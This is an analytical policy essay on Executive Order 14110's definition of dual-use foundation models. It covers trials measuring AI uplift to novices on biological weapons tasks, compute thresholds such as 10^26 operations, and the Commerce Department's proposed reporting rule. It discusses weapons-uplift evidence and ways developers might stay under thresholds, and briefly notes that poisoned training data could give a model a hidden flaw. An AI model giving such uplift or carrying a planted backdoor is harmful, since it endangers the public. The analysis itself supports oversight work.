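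By 2025, models were doing much better on knowledge tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the leading model on the Virology Capabilities Test outperformed 94% of expert virologists, even on questions within their own specialties. Anthropic also ran a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed, the comparison needed to apply the definition's safeguards sentence. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The institute listed no such trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, whose GPT-4 study it evidently did not count.

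In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections against both misuse and theft of the weights than it had used for any earlier model. Anthropic said it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them. It later called the decision precautionary, because it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic science or engineering backgrounds trying to develop CBRN weapons.

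OpenAI took a similar course. In June, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the "high" risk level for biology, and that it was particularly concerned about users with little or no scientific training. OpenAI then classified ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and carry out multi-step research, at that level. According to *Risky Business*, by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, the label reflects a risk that the system could meaningfully help novices. OpenAI said it would be unacceptable to wait for a biological incident before deciding how strong its safeguards should be.

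Both companies acted because they could not rule the danger out. The order's definition instead required a positive finding that a model "exhibits" the ability or could easily gain it. The same inconclusive trial could therefore justify extra safeguards at Anthropic without bringing the model within section 3(k). The precautionary rule seems more sensible for a company choosing its own safeguards, since an attack could come before proof does, but a legal category needs a firmer basis because it imposes duties on companies that may disagree.

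### The laboratory trial with 153 novices

Hong and colleagues tested practical work on a much larger scale. In the summer of 2025 they recruited 153 people with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on laboratory experience. The participants worked alone over eight weeks on five tasks, and the middle three together modeled producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The work involved a virus that laboratories commonly use to carry genes, not a dangerous pathogen. Half the participants had only the internet, while the rest also had the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters.

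Four of the 77 people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. AI may have helped in smaller ways, as people with it tended to get further before they failed and completed the cell culture task (keeping human cells alive and growing) about six days sooner. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

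Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but the observed success rate was lower. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success. Its finding of no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that AI made no difference.

The trial also did not cover several words in the clause. The researchers supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, so it did not test "acquire", and nobody had to "use" anything as a weapon. It came closest to testing "synthesize", but participants did the steps separately. Half the participants were studying biological subjects, though few had much practical experience. An official who took "non-experts" to mean people with no scientific training might want a different group.

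Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks for SecureBio and RAND. They found that the mid-2025 models often gave wrong advice, including on steps that needed no manual skill. In one task, only 29 people in the AI group began the practical stage with a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. The original coding had credited 56 people with the right choice of materials. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes, so a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

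This reanalysis bears on whether practical know-how, which comes only from experience, protects against misuse by beginners, as many people had concluded from the original result. Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that this protection is weaker than often claimed, because the simplest routes to misuse need only basic laboratory skills. The trial gives their argument some support, since more than half of the internet group completed the cell culture task without AI, although the researchers had expected it to be hard for people without a mentor. But very few participants completed the whole sequence, which is a reason for caution about calling the barrier a myth.

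### When is a barrier "substantially" lower?

Two papers published in February 2026 used the order's word "substantially" to report opposite conclusions from trials with novices. Hong and colleagues wrote that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex laboratory procedures. Zhang and colleagues wrote that models "substantially uplift novices" on biological tasks. Their trial tested work done at a computer, such as answering difficult questions and writing code, and accuracy rose from about 5% without AI to over 17% with it.

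The numbers below show how much depends on the choice of task and measure.

| Task | Success without AI | Success with AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three core laboratory tasks (Hong and colleagues) | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 |
| Cell culture alone (Hong and colleagues) | 55.3% | 68.8% | +14 points | 1.25 |
| Work at a computer (Zhang and colleagues) | About 5% | Over 17% | About +12 points | About 3.4 |

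In the cell culture task, 53 of 77 people succeeded with AI and 42 of 76 succeeded without it. The absolute difference is about 14 percentage points, which many people would call substantial, but the ratio of the success rates is only 1.25, which sounds modest. The computer-based tasks had a slightly smaller absolute difference but a ratio of about 3.4. An official who compared differences would therefore treat the two results as similar, while one who compared ratios would see a much larger effect in the computer-based tasks.

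A confidence interval shows the uncertainty from testing a limited number of people. For cell culture, the standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about −2 to +29 percentage points for the difference, and about 0.97 to 1.60 for the ratio. The first interval includes zero and the second includes 1, so the data are compatible with no effect. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, however, the success rates were 79.7% with AI and 62.5% without, a statistically significant difference.

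If the order had defined "substantially" as at least doubling the chance of success, AI would not have substantially lowered the barrier to cell culture, where the whole interval for the ratio of success rates lies below 2. The trial is inconclusive for the three core tasks, because the interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut success by three-quarters or more than doubled it. The results for the computer-based tasks would meet that definition. Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of success and is larger here than the ratio of success rates. Even the low end of its interval, 2.63, implies that accuracy more than doubled from 5%.

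A numerical definition would therefore have settled two of these three cases, but the third needed a bigger trial. The ratio is perhaps the better measure for weapons, since it shows how many times the number of successful attackers would multiply if the number of attempts stayed the same. But a tenfold rise from one in 10,000 only brings the success rate to one in 1,000, so a law would probably also need to set a minimum absolute difference.

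It is harder to decide which task to count. The cell culture and core-task results come from the same people in the same laboratory. The cell culture figures might matter if help with one step is enough. But if "the barrier of entry" means the obstacle to having a finished weapon, the result for the whole sequence is more relevant, and it showed no measurable drop in that barrier. Success at computer-based tasks is even less direct evidence that someone could produce a weapon.

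The trial by Zhang and colleagues also has limits. Only ten people, none with a science background, took the question-and-answer tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test they averaged 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without, compared with 22.2% for experts without AI. On one long virology task, where the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper, AI did not improve results. The researchers suggest this is because participants already had the information they would otherwise have needed to find. AI may therefore help novices most when the obstacle is finding or understanding published knowledge.

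### Judging the models of 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 (22 September 2026) treats the model as able to help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with new ones. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is one of the closest current equivalents to the executive order's weapons clause. In the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic defined this threshold as the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create or obtain and deploy weapons that could cause catastrophic damage.

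That is narrower than section 3(k)(i) in two ways. The weapons must have catastrophic potential, and the help must extend to deployment, whereas under the order help with any one of the listed activities was enough. Its "significantly" is no more precise than the order's "substantially". Almost three years after the order, Anthropic, with full access to its own models and a large testing program, wrote that it is "difficult to say with full confidence" whether a model meets this standard, and that it has conservatively treated its models as if they do.

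In another 2026 exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with a specialist in using language models, planned a defense against a hypothetical crop disease. Two of the biologists were experts in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best team with a microbiologist beat one of the teams with a plant disease expert on every measure. Anthropic agreed with the organizers that AI had largely closed the gap in expertise. If a microbiologist counts as a non-expert in plant disease, this is evidence that AI lowers the barrier for non-experts. The evidence is limited because all the teams used AI, so the exercise could not measure uplift directly.

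Developers are also testing what models can do with little human help. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of tests in which a model predicts experimental results, invents computational methods and carries out a simulated laboratory workflow. These tests of the model's own skill could become more relevant to the weapons clause if automated laboratories let a beginner hand over the practical work, because the user's inexperience would matter less. A trial in which novices ask a chatbot for advice would not measure that kind of help.

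Anthropic did not use the order's wording for every threshold. In March 2025, it added a threshold to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for models that could "substantially uplift" the weapons programs of states with moderate resources. Such programs employ experts, while the order's weapons clause covers only help to non-experts.

### Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons

Almost all of this evidence concerns biology. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 lists ten biological evaluations in its contents, but only one short subsection each on chemical risks and on radiological and nuclear risks. The published trials by RAND, OpenAI, Hong and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues also all concerned biology.

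In the chemical weapons part of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, two chemistry experts judged the model's help comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, but a third gave it 0, the lowest score on the scale. With so few raters and such disagreement, the result could depend on which experts were chosen.

There is even less public evidence on whether models help non-experts obtain radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's protections for Claude Opus 4 covered certain tasks related to all four CBRN types, but the weapons thresholds it used in 2026 name only chemical and biological ones. Results from biological tests don't transfer easily to nuclear weapons, because access to material is a much larger part of the obstacle to building a nuclear bomb than a biological weapon. Much of the information needed to grade an answer about bomb design is also classified, so a private company cannot easily build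 a nuclear counterpart to the Virology Capabilities Test. An official applying the weapons clause to a nuclear or radiological case would have had to rely mainly on government specialists' judgment.

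## The computing-power threshold that decided coverage

In early 2024 nobody could have shown whether GPT-4 met the weapons clause, yet the Commerce Department had to start requiring reports that January. Section 4.2(b) supplied a test that involved no judgment about weapons. Biden told the Secretary of Commerce to define the "technical conditions" under which companies would have to report a model or a computing cluster, and to update them regularly. Until the Secretary did so, the Federal Register text required reports on:

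- any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations
- any model trained with more than 10^23 operations "using primarily biological sequence data", such as the sequences of genes and proteins
- any computing cluster in a single data center with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for AI training and links of over 100 gigabits per second between its machines

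An integer operation is arithmetic on whole numbers, and a floating-point operation is arithmetic on numbers that can have a fractional part. The order sets no level of precision, so an operation on 8-bit numbers counts the same as a more precise one on 16-bit numbers. The Commerce Department proposed permanent conditions in September 2024 but had not adopted them when Trump revoked the order, so the interim thresholds applied for as long as the order did.

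The Institute for Law & AI describes the threshold of 10^26 operations as both necessary and sufficient for a general-purpose model to be subject to reporting. Whether a company had to report such a model therefore depended on the computing power used to train it, not on how dangerous it was. The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25, which is sufficient but not necessary, because the European Commission can also designate models below it.

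Covington and SIIA thought a model had to meet the risk-based definition as well as exceed the computing threshold. Even on their reading, no general-purpose model below 10^26 operations was reportable, whatever it could do. The two readings differ only for a model that is above the threshold and poses little danger. No company is known to have released a general-purpose model that large before the revocation, so the threshold alone determined whether any general-purpose model on the market was reportable.

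The interim test covers a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, but the duties in section 4.2(a) extend to "ongoing or planned" training. Read strictly, the past tense means the test would cover a model only after its training was finished, so the duty to report plans would never apply. A company planning a training run of that size would have been unwise to rely on that reading.

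### Estimating a model's training compute

Anyone who knows two facts about a language model can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a piece of text, on average a little shorter than an English word. To process each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. The computer then works backward through the model to calculate how to adjust each parameter, which takes about four more operations per parameter. The rule ignores some smaller computations.

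Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it took an estimated 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) operations, or about 3.8 × 10^25. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps a public database of AI models, gives the same figure. That is 38% of the 10^26 threshold, which the model would have reached at about 41 trillion tokens, more than two and a half times as many as Meta used. A model with a trillion parameters would reach the threshold at about 16.7 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used.

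For models that use only some of their parameters at a time, such as Mixtral 8x7B, the formula counts only the parameters in use, whereas the size condition in section 3(k) seems to count all of them. A developer could therefore build a model that easily passed the parameter floor while using fairly little computing power.

The other method starts from the hardware. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of the Nvidia A100, a widely used AI chip that can perform 312 trillion operations per second. In a week at full speed, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations. Reaching 10^26 would take about 530,000 chip-weeks, or roughly 10,000 chips running for a year. Chips never run at full speed for that long, so a real training run would need considerably more chips.

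A cluster at the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second would need a million seconds, or about 12 days, to do 10^26 operations. At 40% of its theoretical speed, it would need about a month. A company with a cluster half that size could do the same work in about two months, so it could cross the model threshold without having a cluster to report. Biden used both numbers again in section 4.2(c), on foreign customers of American cloud companies, but there a training run had to both exceed 10^26 operations and take place on a cluster of the reportable size. A foreign customer could in principle have stayed outside that provision by renting fewer machines for longer.

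Outsiders' estimates of training compute are much less reliable when a company publishes neither the model's size nor the amount of training data. In those cases, Epoch AI estimates compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is too imprecise to tell which side of the threshold a model close to it falls on, but the developer can check its own records.

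### Biological models and the case of ESM3

The biological threshold is a thousand times lower than the general one because biological models are much smaller. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* covers nearly a hundred models, over a dozen of them within a factor of ten of the biological threshold. The only model it names as both trained primarily on biological data and above the threshold of 10^23 operations is xTrimoPGLM-100B, a protein model from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap. It has 100 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, which took 6 × 10^23 operations. Its developers finished training it in June 2023, four months before Biden signed the order, and a US reporting requirement could hardly have applied to them anyway.

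Many well-known biological tools fall far below the threshold. Training RoseTTAFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took at most 3.7 × 10^20 operations, according to *Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (2023). The threshold is about 270 times higher. The training ran for four weeks on eight chips and cost around $10,000. The paper concludes that controls on computing power are impractical for tools of this kind.

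The word "primarily" leaves another gap in the biological rule. Galactica, a 120-billion-parameter language model for science, was trained with more than 10^23 operations on data that included large collections of protein and genetic sequences. Because most of the data was text, Epoch AI thought the model probably fell outside the rule. A language model trained with 10^25 operations could be trained on all of the roughly seven billion known protein sequences as a minority of its data, and neither threshold would cover it.

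ESM3, a model from the American company EvolutionaryScale, shows how much the computing threshold and the definition could differ in what they covered. It learns by predicting hidden parts of a protein's sequence, structure and function, and scientists can prompt it to design new proteins. It has designed a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known one. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM3* reports that the 98-billion-parameter model took over 10^24 operations to train, at least ten times the biological threshold.

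That figure is consistent with the 771 billion unique training tokens that EvolutionaryScale lists. By the formula, a single pass through the data takes about 4.5 × 10^23 operations, which already exceeds the 10^23 threshold, and between two and three passes give the published total. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, attribute the total to the smallest version, which has 1.4 billion parameters. This looks like a mistake, since that model would have needed about 165 passes to reach the total and more than 15 to reach 10^23. The threshold may well have covered the version whose weights EvolutionaryScale kept private, but not the small one, whose weights anyone can download.

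The large ESM3 model meets section 3(k)'s requirements for parameter count and self-supervision. It is less clear whether the model is "applicable across a wide range of contexts". EvolutionaryScale mentions uses in medicine, clean energy and the breakdown of plastic, which are different contexts in the ordinary sense, but in all of them the model does the same kind of work, predicting and designing proteins.

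The EU has a similar problem, because its rules on systemic risk apply only to models with "significant generality". Qureshi and colleagues find the AI Act ambiguous about whether a model can be general within one field. The Commission's clearer guidelines suggest treating a model as general-purpose if it used more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, and they list models of weather or physical systems as examples that don't qualify. Qureshi and colleagues conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3, although they would like it to.

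The order's wording probably leads to the same result, since even a very large collection of proteins is hardly "broad data". ESM3 also fits the weapons clause poorly. Qureshi and colleagues judge that it could make four of the seven steps toward a biological attack easier, but mainly for people with enough biological expertise to use it. They suggest that a chatbot without working safeguards could help novices make up for the expertise they lack, in which case much of the reduction in difficulty would come from the chatbot.

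None of these questions arose under Section 4.2(b). If the computing-power threshold alone decided coverage, EvolutionaryScale had to report ESM3, even though the definition most likely did not cover it. The company could have objected that ESM3 also learned from protein structures and functions, and an official would then have had to decide whether its training data was "primarily" sequences.

### Which models crossed the lines

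No general-purpose model is known to have crossed 10^26 while the order was in force. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) found none in Epoch's database on 30 December 2024. The first in that database was Grok 3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). Trump had revoked the order in January, but much of Grok 3's training must have taken place before then, so xAI probably had "ongoing or planned" training to report while the duty still existed. For other companies too, the order's practical effect in 2024 would have been on models in preparation.

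| Model | Released | Estimated operations | Threshold | Share of threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 21% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 10^26 | 38% |
| Grok 3 | 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 460% |
| RoseTTAFold | 2021 | At most 3.7 × 10^20 | 10^23 | 0.4% |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 2023 | 6 × 10^23 | 10^23 | 600% |
| ESM3, largest version | 2024 | Over 10^24 | 10^23 | Over 1,000% |

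Counts of models above 10^26 since then are rough. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites two public models in April 2025. A later list from Epoch AI includes Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4, but Epoch marks its figure of 1.5 × 10^26 for Claude Opus 4 as speculative, and the true figure could easily be below the threshold. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, May 2026) still referred to "only a handful", but relied on Epoch pages from 2025 for this. The largest known training run in Epoch AI's 2026 summary is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26.

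The actual number is probably higher than a handful, because several leading developers do not publish enough for anyone to make a direct estimate. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts fewer, with a median of 81 by the end of 2028. On either forecast, a threshold that no released model had reached in 2024 would cover dozens of models or more within a few years.

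### Computing power as a proxy for danger

Heim and Koessler, who were then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the fullest case for thresholds of this kind. They argue that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable and so can do more harm. Compute is also easy to calculate, even before training starts, and a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold spares small developers.

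They recommend compute as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, not as a measure of danger, and say that tests of the model itself should then determine what precautions it needs. The order mostly worked this way, because crossing the threshold required a company to report but did not stop it from releasing anything. This is a good answer to the complaint that some huge models are harmless, since a false alarm leads only to some paperwork. The approach deals less well with dangerous models below the threshold, because nobody examines them more closely.

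As training methods improve, developers need less compute for the same ability, so such misses become more likely. Heim and Koessler reply that the change is gradual and that regulators can adjust the number. The richest companies also benefit from the same improvements, so a new dangerous ability will usually appear first in a very large model. But the weapons clause describes an absolute level of danger. If a model above the threshold can help a beginner make a nerve agent, a model with the same skill two years later is just as dangerous, even if its developer needed a tenth of the compute.

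Work done after the main training run causes a more immediate problem, because it can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, according to Heim and Koessler. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold, could then perform like one trained with 10^26 or more. Heim and Koessler would still leave fine-tuning out of the count, because it usually adds only about 1% to the compute and many different companies may fine-tune the same model.

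The order doesn't make clear whether fine-tuning compute counts toward the threshold, as Pistillo and Villalobos point out. They would count it once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then fine-tunes it with another 2 × 10^25. The total exceeds the order's threshold of 10^26 operations, but the main run does not. Heim and Koessler's method would leave the model out, while Pistillo and Villalobos would include it, since the fine-tuning used 22% as much compute as the original run. Pistillo and Villalobos's rule seems better suited to a legal threshold because it ignores the small adjustments that worry Heim and Koessler but still prevents a company from avoiding the threshold by splitting one large run into two.

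Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one, is harder to deal with. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and related techniques can reduce the compute needed by up to about a factor of ten. If one company owns both models and the larger is above the threshold, the government at least knows about the larger one. If the larger model is also below the threshold, or belongs to someone else, the government may hear nothing from the developer of the smaller model.

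Computing power used when a model answers a question does not count toward the threshold. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they reply, and Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer can, within limits, replace about 99% of the training compute. A model trained with 10^24 operations might then match one trained with 10^26. The higher cost of each answer gives some protection against mass fraud or spam, but little against a person who wants a weapon, because that person may need only a few dozen good answers.

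According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than anyone had used before, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. This is evidence against using compute to rank the leading models. It matters less for a threshold, which only has to separate the leading models from the rest. Epoch's speculative estimate puts Claude Opus 4 over the order's threshold too.

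Maldonado argues in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that definitions based on these numbers have "no strong technical basis". The link between compute and performance is well established, so this goes too far as a criticism of compute in general. It is a fairer criticism of 10^26, because no experiment had shown that models become dangerous at that point. The number was about five times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, and the companies' July 2023 commitments also applied to models more powerful than those on the market. The drafters may have wanted a threshold just above existing models, so that the government would hear about the next generation before it arrived.

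A computing-power threshold has to be updated over time, and Heim and Koessler give reasons to move it in either direction. More efficient training is a reason to lower it. It might need to be raised if models above it prove fairly harmless, or if cheaper computing brings in many small developers. Maldonado proposes that a federal testing center write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly. That definition would cover efficient and distilled models, but it would also bring back the measurement problems that the threshold had let the Commerce Department avoid.

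### Where the thresholds went next

The AI Diffusion Framework, an export-control rule from the last days of the Biden administration, reused the order's general threshold by placing requirements on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Several state laws on frontier models use the same figure.

The biological threshold did not spread in the same way. The Commerce Department left it out of the permanent conditions it proposed in September 2024, and the state laws have no equivalent. Misuse was still a concern in 2025, when Villalobos and Atanasov expanded Epoch's dataset to more than 360 biological models and found that fewer than 3% had any safeguards against it, although the most capable models tended to have more. They also found that growth in the models' training compute slowed after 2021, so a threshold of 10^23 might have stayed useful for longer than the general one.

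The computing-power threshold survived, with a different number, in the Treasury Department's rule on outbound investment, which took effect on 2 January 2025. The rule restricts American investment in Chinese companies that work on certain sensitive technologies. It prohibits investment in the development of AI systems trained with more than 10^25 operations, or with more than 10^24 if the training data is primarily biological sequences. Investors must notify the Treasury if they invest in the development of a system above 10^23 that the prohibition does not cover. The rule rests on a separate order that Biden signed in August 2023, so revoking Executive Order 14110 did not affect it.

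The Treasury's general threshold is ten times lower than the reporting rule's, and its biological threshold is ten times higher. The biological threshold is therefore a tenth of the general one, where it had been a thousandth. If a Chinese company were developing a protein model on the scale of xTrimoPGLM-100B, at 6 × 10^23 operations, an American investor would have to notify the Treasury but could go ahead, unless the model was meant for a prohibited use such as military intelligence. If the protein model were on the scale of ESM3, the investment would be illegal because the model would be just over the biological threshold.

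## The reporting duties and the proposed Commerce rule

Companies had to report models above the computing-power threshold, and Section 4.2(a) of Executive Order 14110 specified what information they had to give the government.

### What companies had to report

The duties concerning models fell on companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" them. The order does not define what counts as demonstrating intent. A public announcement would presumably have been enough, and a very large purchase of chips might have been. The separate duty on computing clusters also covered individuals and "other organizations or entities". A university with a powerful enough supercomputer had to report its location and capacity, but it is less clear that a university training a model counted as a "company".

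A company had to describe its current and planned training, along with the physical and digital measures it took to protect that training from "sophisticated threats". The requirement covered tampering as well as theft, since a spy who slips material into the training data might give the finished model a hidden flaw.

The company also had to report who owned the model weights, who possessed them and how it protected them. The owner and the possessor can differ, for example when a developer stores its weights with a cloud company. This duty suits closed models best, because once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can hold a copy and the developer cannot list everyone who does.

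The red-teaming duty had two stages. After NIST issued its testing guidance, companies would report how their models performed in tests based on it and what they had done to improve safety. Until then, they had to report the results of "any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on a short list of topics. The order did not require them to run any tests, so a company that had never tested its model for biological risks had no results to disclose on that topic. This gave companies a small incentive not to test, although the largest developers had already promised in July 2023 to test for such risks.

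### The interim wording on weapons tests

Unlike the weapons clause in the definition, the weapons item on the interim list omits "substantially", refers to "non-state actors" instead of "non-experts", and mentions only biological weapons.

Without the word "substantially", a company had to report even tests that found little or no effect. If OpenAI had tested a covered model in a trial like its inconclusive one of GPT-4, it would have had to report the results. This is sensible for a duty meant to gather evidence, because officials could learn from inconclusive results and companies did not have to decide what "substantially" meant before disclosing them.

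The reference to "non-state actors" widens the scope to include tests of how much a model helps experts, such as the biologists in OpenAI's trial. Neither this phrase nor "non-experts" covers help to a government's weapons scientists.

The restriction to biological weapons narrows the reporting duty. A large model that could guide a beginner through making a nerve agent but was poor at biology would meet the definition, yet the interim list would not require the company to report the chemical tests that revealed this ability. Under the order, a company's report "shall include" the listed results, so the list is a minimum and officials could have asked for more. The order gives no reason for leaving out chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. One possible reason is that tests for those risks were, and still are, much less developed.

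### The survey of January 2024

The Commerce Department gave the job to its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls and industry surveys. According to the rule BIS later proposed, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), it issued a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline. BIS sent the survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, but did not name them in the proposal. The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers* that major AI developers and providers of computing power answered the survey.

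Officials described the survey in broader terms than the order supports. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, said that it required companies to tell the department "every time they train a new large language model", as quoted in *AI Tech Giants Will Have to Report Training and Safety Tests*. Most new language models were far below the computing-power threshold. Ben Buchanan, the White House adviser, said that the government wanted to know that systems were safe before release and that companies "need to meet that bar", according to Carrier Management (2024). The order set no safety standard for release. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) of 29 January was more accurate, stating that agencies had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report "vital information", especially safety test results.

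The public knows very little about the companies' answers. In October 2024, the Department of Commerce's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* stated that companies had reported red-team results, plans to train powerful models, and large computing clusters. It gave no names, numbers or findings. The Defense Production Act prohibits the government from publishing such answers unless the president determines that keeping them secret would harm national defense. The public therefore cannot tell whether any company reported that its model made biological weapons easier to obtain.

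The department's statement is also slightly puzzling, since no general-purpose model above 10^26 operations had come out by then. The test results must have concerned unreleased models, biological models, or models that companies did not strictly have to report. The last explanation seems quite likely, because a company planning a model above the threshold had no results for it yet and would naturally have described the tests of its current model when asked about testing.

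### How the proposed rule would have worked

The January questionnaire collected information once, but the order required it "on an ongoing basis". On 9 September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a permanent system and gave the public until 11 October to comment. The rule would have added a new section to the bureau's regulations on industrial surveys. BIS described the January questionnaire as a "pilot survey" in its press release, *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024).

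A company would have started the process by emailing BIS each quarter, on 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, to report any training run or computing cluster above the thresholds, including those it planned for the next six months. A company planning to start a large training run in September would have had to report it by 15 April.

BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 calendar days to answer. If BIS found the answers incomplete, the company would have had 14 days to resubmit them. It would have had seven days to answer any clarifying questions, though it could have asked for longer. The proposal set no deadlines for BIS and did not require a company to stop training or delay a release while questions were outstanding. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm that each quarter until it had done so for seven quarters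 in a row.

The questions would have covered training, weights and red-team results, the three subjects listed in the order. BIS added "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, along with any activities or risks that raised national security concerns. It presented this fourth subject as a requirement of section 4.2(a)(i), but the order lists only three. The addition would have let the bureau ask about almost anything related to safety.

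The proposal clarified several points in the order. It applied to "covered U.S. persons", a term that included individuals as well as organizations, and its definition of a company mentioned academic institutions. It replaced the order's vague phrase "demonstrating an intent" with a plan to act within six months. The trigger was "conducting any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations, so the duty no longer seemed to begin only after training had finished.

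The proposal defined training to include fine-tuning. But it did not specify when two rounds of training count as one run, so a developer might still have stayed below the threshold by splitting its training in two.

| | Interim test in the order | BIS proposal |
|---|---|---|
| General models | Trained with more than 10^26 operations | Training run of more than 10^26 operations, current or planned within six months |
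| Biological models | More than 10^23 operations | No separate threshold |
| Location of a cluster | A single data center | No such condition |
| Network speed | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Capacity of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, "without sparsity" |
| Timing of reports | "On an ongoing basis" | Quarterly |

"Sparsity" here means a shortcut in which a chip skips some multiplications by zero, which lets its maker advertise a higher speed. A cluster of Nvidia A100s would need about 320,000 chips to reach the threshold at their ordinary top speed, but only half as many at the advertised speed with sparsity, which is twice as high. The "without sparsity" wording and the requirement for a faster network would have excluded some clusters that the order covered. But BIS dropped the requirement that all the machines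 be in one data center, so a cluster spread over neighboring buildings could have counted if its connections were fast enough.

### What the rule kept of the definition

BIS copied the order's whole definition of a dual-use foundation model into the proposed regulation, including all three risk examples and the safeguards sentence. If the rule had been finalized, this wording, written without public comment, would have become part of the Code of Federal Regulations, the permanent collection of federal agencies' rules.

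The definition would have had a limited role in the proposed rule. The duty to notify BIS depended on a training run for "any AI model", whether or not the model was dangerous. The term "dual-use foundation model" mattered mainly at the next stage, because most of the follow-up questions concerned such models. A company with a huge but harmless model would have had to notify BIS, but it could then have argued that it had no dual-use foundation model to answer questions about.

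In its explanation of the rule, the bureau describes the requirements as "intended to apply" to dual-use foundation models that meet the technical conditions. This supports the narrower reading held by Covington and SIIA, that a model had to meet both the definition and the technical conditions. In a dispute, however, the wording of the regulation would normally have carried more weight than the explanation, so the numerical threshold alone would probably have determined who had to notify BIS.

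The proposed rule dropped the biological threshold. BIS said it would cover models trained mainly on biological sequences in a separate survey, but gave no date. The protein model ESM3, which the interim test had probably covered, would have been well below the only remaining threshold for models.

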